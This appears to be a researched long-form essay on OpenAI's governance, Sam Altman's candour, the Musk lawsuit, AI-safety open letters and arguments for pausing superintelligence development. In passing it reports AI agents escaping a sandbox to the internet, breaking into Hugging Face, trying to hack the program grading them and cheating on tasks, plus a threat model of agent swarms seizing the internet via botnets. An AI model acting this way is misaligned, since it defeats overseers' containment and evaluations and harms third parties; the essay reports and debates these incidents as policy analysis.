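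The argument holds only if somebody will build AGI whether or not OpenAI does, it matters who gets there first, and OpenAI would be more careful than the company it overtook. It also requires that OpenAI's joining the race not make everyone so much hastier that the benefit disappears.

That last condition can change the conclusion, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Google alone would have run a 20% risk of catastrophe, OpenAI would run a 10% risk, and OpenAI has an even chance of finishing first if it enters the race. The overall risk then falls to 15%. But if competition leaves both companies less time for safety work and adds six percentage points to each figure, the overall risk is 21%, and the world would have been slightly safer without OpenAI.

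Critics think that competition among AI companies has made development less safe. OpenAI set out to be a counterweight to Google. Amodei then left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a safer alternative, and Musk, who had also left, founded xAI. Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from the general public until ChatGPT increased the pressure to release one. Farrow told WNYC Studios that there is a fair argument that the companies are now in "something of a race to the bottom" on safety. This history weakens the claim that adding a careful competitor makes a race safer, but it does not prove the critics right, because nobody knows what Google would have done by 2026 without a serious rival.

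Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors, wrote that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). They concluded from their time on its board that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

Altman's case for OpenAI now rests less on being first and more on being willing to stop. The day after he promised safety cases in September 2026, Fortune quoted him as saying that "we will not put the world in harm's way to get there". OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused again in September, after a model got out of its sandbox (a sealed test environment) and reached the internet. Pausing is more careful than continuing, but both pauses followed escapes that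 a careful developer is supposed to prevent.

### Whether he can be trusted with the decision

In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him, which it did five months later.

When the board announced on 17 November 2023 that it had fired Altman, the only reason it gave was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job (Fortune, 2023). Four of the six directors had voted him out: Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Brockman resigned within hours. By 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a job, and 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever was among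 them, and he apologised for his part in the firing. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a board seat.

In her May 2024 account, Toner accused Altman of "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes lying outright. She denied outsiders' guess that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors. Her best-known example is that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that when she co-wrote a paper rating Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's, he lied to other directors to get her off the board. Hetzner notes that although such remarks could be put down to resentment after a failed coup, other people were making similar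 accusations at the time.

OpenAI's answer is the review that followed Altman's firing. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, according to OpenAI (2023). WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary but no full report. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It criticised the old board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

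WilmerHale concluded that the board gave its real reasons when it announced that Altman was "not consistently candid." That finding establishes what the directors believed, but WilmerHale did not state in its summary whether Altman had lied to them. The summary also does not support the popular account in which a safety-minded board tried to stop a reckless executive from building too fast. Safety was involved indirectly, because a board cannot supervise a dangerous technology if it cannot believe what its chief executive tells it.

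OpenAI's exit agreements contained a clause under which departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. When reporters exposed the clause in May 2024, Altman confirmed it, said OpenAI had never used it, and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI". He also said he had not known about the clause. A former employee contradicted this in a 2025 court filing, and no court has settled who is right.

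The longest investigation so far appeared in The New Yorker in April 2026. Farrow and Marantz talked to more than a hundred people and interviewed Altman repeatedly. Reporters had wondered for years what Sutskever had seen. Marantz told WNYC Studios that an accumulation of small things led Sutskever to say that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button". Sutskever's secret memos to the board contained no single damning fact.

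The reporters' examples vary greatly in weight:

- **Selling AGI to states.** Executives discussed a plan to set the United States, China and Russia bidding against one another for the technology, and some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI accepts that the idea came up, but says it was one of many and came to nothing.
- **The Pentagon contract.** In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Marantz said Altman publicly supported Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the same contract, which OpenAI then got.
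- **Table tennis.** Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to have been a champion player, and then found that he was one of the worst in the office. Altman said that it was probably a joke.

Most interviewees said they could not rely on what Altman told them. Farrow takes a milder view than many of his sources, some of whom used words like "sociopathic". He thinks Altman tends to tell people what they want to hear. Altman talked to him about being a people pleaser and said he had had to adapt as circumstances changed.

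Farrow and Marantz also spent months investigating lurid rumours about Altman's private life and found no evidence for them. Farrow said that rivals were pushing these stories hard, including intermediaries of Musk, some of whom Musk paid. This matters when weighing the accusations against Altman, since several of the people who distrust him most run or work for competitors, although Toner and McCauley do not.

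Some critics object to one person having so much power over AI, whether or not he is honest. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that he would not want Altman deciding alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a bioweapon. The events of 2023 support this argument more strongly than any of the anecdotes do. The board lawfully used its power to fire Altman, which he had held up as a safeguard, but he was reinstated within a week because the staff and investors took his side.

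### The founding promise

Altman, Musk and the other founders set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, so that no single person or profit-seeking company would control advanced AI. By 2017 they had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to compete. Musk wanted control of the planned commercial arm, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

OpenAI adopted an unusual structure in 2019. A for-profit subsidiary could take investment, but the nonprofit's board controlled it and owed its duty to the mission. Investors' returns were capped, at up to 100 times their money for the earliest, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. This structure was still in place when the board fired Altman.

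In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to take control away from the nonprofit and leave it with shares in a for-profit public benefit corporation. In a letter called *Not For Private Gain*, former employees, law professors and Geoffrey Hinton asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. The letter went to them because they supervise charities, and OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware. A coalition of California charities, foundations and labour groups campaigned separately, mainly because they feared that the public would lose assets that belonged to it.

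OpenAI conceded the main point in May 2025, saying after talks with both attorneys general that the nonprofit would stay in control. The revised deal closed that October, and both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. It removed the limit on investors' profits and made the business a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the foundation can halt a model's release.

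The campaigners therefore won part of what they had asked for. On paper, the foundation's control does not depend on its stake in the company, which was about 26% at the restructuring and is now around 22.5%, slightly less than Microsoft's. But when the deal closed, the foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members, so the foundation would mostly be supervising itself. Farrow describes OpenAI as "functionally" a for-profit institution. During the dispute, OpenAI subpoenaed several of the groups that had opposed it and asked about links to Musk. The groups called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it wanted to know who was paying for the campaign.

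Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), his lawyers argued that the nonprofit had become a "shell" once staff and intellectual property moved to the for-profit company, and that OpenAI gave up its commitment to safety and open source after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. They wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

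OpenAI's lawyers replied that the money came without conditions, that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor. They also argued that OpenAI could not have afforded to compete with Google DeepMind without restructuring (The Decoder, 2026). In an April court filing, OpenAI (2026) recalled that Musk had once told the judge the company might never get the attorneys general's approval.

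The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue after noticing the conduct he complained of, and they believed he had noticed it in 2021 or earlier. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the case. The verdict form covered only the timing, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

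Musk quickly pointed this out. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his post: "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He also announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that it might be hard to win, according to Fortune (2026). No appeal ruling had appeared by early December.

The judge had ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, so even a victory on the merits would have established little about the dangers of AGI. About half a dozen protesters with anti-AI posters stood behind the lawyers as they spoke to reporters.

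### Are the warnings marketing?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to lead Google's ethical AI team, have for years made a different criticism. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which they co-wrote, argued that a language model stitches together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. On this view, warnings about a superhuman mind make the product seem more capable than it is and draw attention away from harm that companies are already doing, such as taking people's work without consent and underpaying the workers who label data. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat people who promise utopia and people who predict doom as believers in the same myth.

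The journalist Karen Hao makes a more political version of the case in *Empire of AI* (2025). She compares OpenAI to a colonial empire that takes land, data and cheap labour and justifies this with a civilising mission. In her account, that mission is AGI, and because nobody can define it, the company can use it to justify almost anything. She argues that fear of AGI helps OpenAI as much as hope does, since both make it seem urgent that the right people build it first.

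Others suspect that the companies want rules that would keep competitors out. When Altman asked the Senate in 2023 to license powerful AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused him of trying to capture the regulator. Large companies can afford licences and audits more easily than start-ups or volunteers who publish free models. LeCun had an interest too, as Meta was giving its models away. OpenAI replied that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold of capability without licences or audits.

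The claim that the warnings are mainly marketing leads to predictions that one can check.

| If the warnings are mainly marketing, one would expect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings for customers and investors that insiders do not believe | Altman used fear to recruit staff and win over Musk | Altman wrote about extinction before OpenAI existed; over 1,200 AI company employees asked for tools to slow down |
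| The darkest language when the company most needs money | Fear was part of the pitch when OpenAI was starting out | Altman's essays were at their sunniest in 2025, before a record funding round |
| Support only for limits that cost rivals more | Anthropic already practises much of what it wants the law to require | OpenAI paused its own training; Anthropic delayed its next model |
| No agreement from people with nothing to sell | Many who warn hold shares in AI companies | Hinton left Google to speak freely; a departing OpenAI researcher was willing to give up his shares |
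| Products too weak to be dangerous | The best models still fall short of a good employee in some tests | OpenAI's agents broke into another company |

The fundraising evidence is the hardest to reconcile with the theory that doom is a sales pitch. Marantz pointed out to WNYC Studios that Altman's older posts warned of a rogue AI that could wipe out humanity, while the newer ones promised a cure for cancer. OpenAI then closed a round of about $122 billion, the largest in history. If doom were the best sales pitch, Altman probably wouldn't have dropped it just before asking for the most money. Farrow's observation that Altman tends to want what his listener wants fits the evidence better. Altman talked about danger to frightened scientists in 2015 and about abundance to investors ten years later. That is a reason to distrust his emphasis at any given moment, but it does not make the danger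 imaginary. His pitch to the scientists worked because they were already frightened before he spoke to them.

Even the limits that set AI companies back matter less than they may seem to. When Amodei postponed the start of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January, he lost at least six weeks in a very competitive year. He also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and admitted that he had earlier called for 60. No company does this for publicity alone if it expects to lose customers. But the companies chose these limits, kept them to what they could tolerate, and can drop them at any time.

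The communication scholar Karpf (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thinks Amodei believes what he says, but says he can't give Altman or Musk the same credit. He objects that every part of Amodei's plan suits Anthropic, which was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He is particularly critical of embedded evaluators, which Altman has also promised. Banks have supervisors on site because the government requires it, whereas AI companies would admit evaluators voluntarily. Karpf expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which was supposed to check Enron's books.

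His argument is stronger than the accusation that the developers are lying, because a rule can follow from a real fear and still favour the company that proposed it. But regulatory capture explains Altman's motives better in some years than in others. Biden administration officials told Farrow and Marantz that he had pressed them for stricter regulation, while under Trump he told the Senate that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. If he had mainly wanted to shut out rivals with licences, he would have kept asking for them.

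### Oversold or too powerful

AI results have made the claim that the technology is mostly hype out of date. An AI that could only rearrange what people had already written would not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem or proved the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written the answers down. Bender's view that a model does not understand what it produces is still tenable, but it is no longer a guide to what a model will be unable to do. Whatever the merits of the reasons Marcus gave in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, progress does not appear to have stalled since then.

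Other parts of the sceptics' case have lasted better. Altman himself expected businesses to change faster than they did, and has told reporters that there is a bubble. Marantz described how AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers buy from one another in a circle, which people online mock with a picture of an extension cord plugged into itself. Hao's and Gebru's complaints about labour and data hold however capable the models are, and they become more pressing as the models improve, because more powerful AI gives a company more reason to want people's work and makes it easier to do without them.

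The critics disagree with one another about what would help. Toner and McCauley want outside regulation because the technology could be very dangerous, but Bender thinks a special agency for superhuman AI would look like an official endorsement of the sales pitch for it. Musk, who runs a for-profit AI company himself, told the court that Altman had stolen a charity. Marcus has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, yet he signed the 2023 call for a pause and worries about bioweapons, because he thinks an unreliable system can be dangerous without being highly intelligent.

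Farrow told WNYC Studios that he began unconvinced by the talk of a transformative technology, but that a year of reporting on Altman and OpenAI left him more convinced.

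## The open letters that asked for a pause or a ban

Altman's critics disagree about the danger, but many of them have signed the same open letters. The signers of the 2023 call for a pause included Marcus, who has doubts about language models, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who fears that machines will become too capable to control.

### How an open letter works

An open letter has no legal force, so its effect depends on who signs it and who pays attention. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, wrote the 2023 letter. They consulted Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Others first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. Reporters got it under embargo, and anyone could add their name online after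 publication.

Drafters have to choose between making specific demands and attracting many signatories, because every detail gives someone a reason to refuse. Almost everyone can sign a call for "care", but it requires nobody to change anything. Drafters who specify a limit, an inspector and a penalty lose the people who would have preferred a different limit.

An open letter succeeds most clearly when companies or governments do what the signatories ask. Organisers often also want to create what the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls "common knowledge". Suppose most researchers at a laboratory would like to slow down, but each thinks the others would laugh at the idea. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as proof of being alone. A public list of names can show them that others agree, even if no company changes its plans.

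Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed this kind of success for the pause letter. In Albergotti's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), he said that his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown, and that he had never expected an immediate pause. This was a convenient answer, since six months had passed without one. Days after the letter was published, the institute had said its "central hope" was that the racing companies would pause and coordinate. It could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but it is fair to judge the letter by both aims.

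### March 2023: six months

A month before the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems. The institute quoted the passage in its letter and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The letter called for a public, verifiable pause by every key developer on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Companies could keep selling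 existing products and working on smaller models.

Fortune (2023) pointed out that the drafters had not explained how anyone would verify a pause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face whose research they had cited, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested measuring the computation used in a training run, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not know exactly where the limit lay.

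The institute said that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by 31 March, and the public count eventually reached 31,810. Musk was the most famous signatory, and his foundation was one of the institute's major donors. Less than four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. Other signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made image generators. The Decoder also counted three researchers from DeepMind, which the pause would have affected directly.

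Some of the names on the letter were false. The journalist Brandon Gorrell reported in Pirate Wires that Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list before the embargo ended. Anthony Aguirre, who ran the campaign with Tegmark, told Gorrell that the institute had removed both names and tightened its checks, but Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared too. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'* (2023) reported that the false names also included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter. The institute blamed the problem on the letter leaking early on social media, and stopped displaying new names while it caught up.

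This damaged the letter's credibility, because an open letter depends mostly on who signs it. People who worked in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust any of the list. The Center for AI Safety later confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, and the Future of Life Institute now uses email checks, spam filters and staff review.

No leading developer paused. Altman said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). In April he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but this was the company's own timetable. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini. Meta released Llama 2 in July, and in September Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) compared the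 supposed pause to a starting gun.

None of these companies released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, so anyone who looked only at releases might have thought they were complying. This is one reason verification matters.

Politicians responded more readily than companies did. The Senate held hearings, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments, and Britain began planning an international summit. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before most people saw the letter, and the model would have attracted attention anyway. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires* (2023), Russell said that governments had begun paying attention to the warning, while Marcus saw a lot of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

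Aguirre told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023) that the British summit was now the best hope of slowing AI down, a more modest goal than a six-month pause. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, accused the drafters of "virtue signaling" and thought they had lost credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they would need.

### Wrong danger, wrong length, wrong year

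The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as evidence of AI's risks. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors replied with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They objected that the letter's imaginary "powerful digital minds" distracted people from present harms, including a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products produce.

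They also rejected the idea that society can choose only how fast to go. They described the race as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". A six-month pause would have left that motive in place, and the companies would have resumed the same work in the autumn.

Gebru and colleagues exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its drafters had asked for liability and for ways to identify synthetic media, and the four critics supported the latter. But nothing in the text would have helped a badly paid data labeller or an artist whose work a company had copied. The institute replied that it took present harms seriously, had supported the European Union's AI Act, and did not see concerns about present harms and future risks as mutually exclusive. Legislation can address both, but they compete more for press attention, which was most of what the letter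 could win.

Yudkowsky (2023) had the opposite complaint. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, written for Time, he said a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign the letter because he thought the drafters were "asking for too little". It had taken more than sixty years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that a failure at the first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with states willing to bomb data centres that violated it.

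The institute conceded that the necessary work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and presented the pause as a way to build political will. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. A pause short enough to satisfy people worried about China was far too short for Yudkowsky, and a thirty-year pause would give rivals plenty of time to catch up.

In September 2026, Amodei objected that the proposal had come too early. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time in 2023, when the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He argued that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks the current models are so informative that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but it does not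 apply to the rest of the letter. Governments could have started setting up regulators and training auditors in 2023 without waiting for more dangerous models.

### May 2023: one sentence

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement on 30 May, only 22 words long. The signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

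The statement deliberately left out who should do this, how, and what anyone should give up. The centre wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might overcome this. Any policy would have divided the signatories. Without one, someone who wanted a ban and someone who wanted only more research could both sign honestly.

This also allowed the heads of the companies to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as signatories, along with executives from Microsoft and Google. Meta's leaders did not sign. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two weeks earlier, and the statement didn't conflict with that request or with training another model. Pranksters had added his name and Gates's to the March letter, but both men did sign this statement.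 Goudarzi (2023) put the total at more than 350 signatories, barely one per cent of the number who eventually signed the pause letter, but some of them could have stopped the work themselves.

After that, a company whose chief executive had signed could no longer easily dismiss extinction as a worry of a few outsiders. But the signatories hadn't promised anything, so nobody could accuse them of breaking a promise when they carried on developing AI.

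### October 2025: a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute returned to a concrete demand with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The text is almost as short as the extinction statement, but it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in.

In 2023 the institute had set its limit at the power of a particular model, but the new statement set it at a kind of machine that did not yet exist. This allowed people who like AI to sign. In Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, several signatories asked for more AI tools in medicine and science, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wanted them developed "rapidly". The disadvantage is that a laboratory could not tell from the statement what it had to stop doing immediately, because companies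 that say they are aiming for superintelligence work towards it through a series of ordinary training runs.

The signatories were unusually varied. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been America's highest-ranking military officer, joined the actor Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The chief executives who had signed in May 2023 did not sign this time. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the centre's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* (2025) covered the statement, and the institute's count later passed 134,000.

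Russell, who signed, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the text uses the word "prohibition", and it also requires public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. Voters could reject a safe superintelligence because they did not want to lose their jobs to it.

The scientific condition is also unclear. Suppose that in 2029 four out of five AI researchers think a design is safe, but most of them work for the companies that would build it, and Bengio and Hinton disagree. The signatories named no body to decide whether that counts as consensus. Until someone creates one, the ban could end too easily or never end, depending on who judges whether the condition has been met.

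### 2026: the employees' letter

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown. They fear that automated AI research could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They want the effort to be international because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Amodei linked to the letter's site, pacingthefrontier.com, when he wrote about pacing.

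Reuters reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, among other groups, during the dispute over its restructuring. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result. The staff who signed were therefore not defying their employers, although some wanted to go much further than the companies did.

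The list opened with 1,134 names, and Willison later counted 1,324. A copy made on the first day shows that 267 people signed anonymously. Mowshowitz's blog quoted estimates that about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind signed. Senior researchers were heavily represented, and Musk's company was notably absent.

Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks people must slow the race to survive. A colleague who also signed wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers* (2026) that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

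Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the text clause by clause and found it too soft. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and begin by saying it could greatly improve people's commutes. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean an agent breaking out of a test environment or machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought it had to be. He thought the drafters had said about as much as they could without losing important signatories.

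Other letters and declarations in 2026 came from further outside the industry:

- **March:** Unions, churches and campaign groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.
- **July:** Nobel laureates and religious leaders who met at the Vatican urged governments to halt the arms races in both AI and nuclear weapons, as Diaz-Maurin (2026) reported in *AI for peace*.
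- **October:** Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists who wanted a global oversight body, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* (2026).
- **Autumn:** Video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them promoted Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. The organisers ask for a postcode so that they can send each signature to the person's own representative, which makes it as much a constituents' petition as an open letter.

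The Future of Life Institute was not satisfied with pacing. In September, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such proposals in *Statement* but wanted practical solutions. On 18 November the institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement aimed only at Anthropic, whose chief executive had been the best-known advocate of pacing for two months. On the same day Geoff Ralston, Altman's successor as president of Y Combinator, published *Stop!* (2026), a letter in which he asked everyone building frontier AI to work instead on specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

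### What the signatories asked for, and what followed

| Letter | What would stop | Trigger | End | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Training beyond GPT-4 | None; immediate | After at least six months | The labs, or else governments |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Nothing named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | None; immediate | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not named |
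| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Nothing yet | Left for later | Left for later | To be worked out internationally, with US support |
| *#TeamHuman* (autumn 2026) | Nothing outright; a worldwide slowdown | None; immediate | Not named | Governments, through international agreements |

Signatories closer to frontier AI development ask for less. Outsiders wanted a pause and then a ban, while company heads signed a sentence that demanded nothing and employees asked for tools that someone might use later. Self-interest explains part of this, but insiders also know that their company cannot stop the others. Their mild requests may be better evidence of danger than the outsiders' strong ones, since a slowdown could cost insiders a lot of money.

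The letters have clearly influenced the language of the debate. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' site for his own plan, and Altman was using it too within a day of Amodei's essay. Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence less than a year after the institute's statement, though the timing does not prove that the statement led to the bill.

There is much less evidence that a letter has stopped anyone from training a model. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 came after its own systems had escaped. Amodei said he changed his mind about slowing down because of how fast AI was improving itself and the attack on Hugging Face, not because of a letter.

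## The case for stopping, and the objections to it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", every human being will die. Many people who want a pause think the risk is much lower, and their case doesn't depend on catastrophe being certain. They argue that superintelligence may come soon, nobody can yet reliably align or control it, a failure could be permanent, and competition stops any one developer from waiting. They conclude that developers should agree to stop until someone has shown that it is safe to continue.

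### The premises

**Superintelligence may come soon.** *AI 2040*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the companies will take one to ten years to build it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). AI's recent proofs in mathematics and its growing share of the work at AI companies make such dates more believable than they were in 2023.

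The best evidence against predictions that superintelligence will come soon is in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check, such as proofs, and open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. But they still expect capabilities to improve quickly, and the premise of the case for stopping is only that superintelligence *may* come soon. A one-in-five chance within ten years would be enough to justify precautions.

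**Nobody can reliably align or control AGI.** Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow an AI rather than build it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals off those numbers. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food that they now also satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. A trained system may likewise pursue goals that matched its developers' wishes only during training.

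*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points to more mundane failures. Users can still talk models out of their rules, and models cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts. Both problems should be far easier to fix than aligning a superintelligence. Amodei notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to hack the program that graded them, and that some sacrificed themselves for the group. Yet they kept to their rule against manipulating people, so training does instil some limits. All this is good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but much weaker evidence for the book's claim that disaster is almost certain.

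**Failure could be irreversible.** Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive mass unemployment or an engineered pandemic, but not a system capable of permanently disempowering people. Nobody can test this directly, and people have recovered from every AI accident so far. In September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could still rebuild after such a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These opinions show that the fear is common among experts, but they don't measure the risk itself.

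**Competition stops any one developer from waiting long.** OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's postponed training run show that a leading company can wait for weeks, but none has waited for a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

Katja Grace, who led the survey of researchers, questioned this kind of fatalism in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She listed valuable technologies that people have held back, including human cloning, nuclear power and some medical research. She also argued that a race makes sense only if the winner gets something worth having, so if AGI would kill whoever built it first, a developer who understood this would have no reason to race.

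Someone who accepts all four premises could still prefer a different precaution. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences centred on society's ability to absorb shocks. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, are cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against. They also point out that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller than a 10% chance of extinction.

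### What a treaty would require

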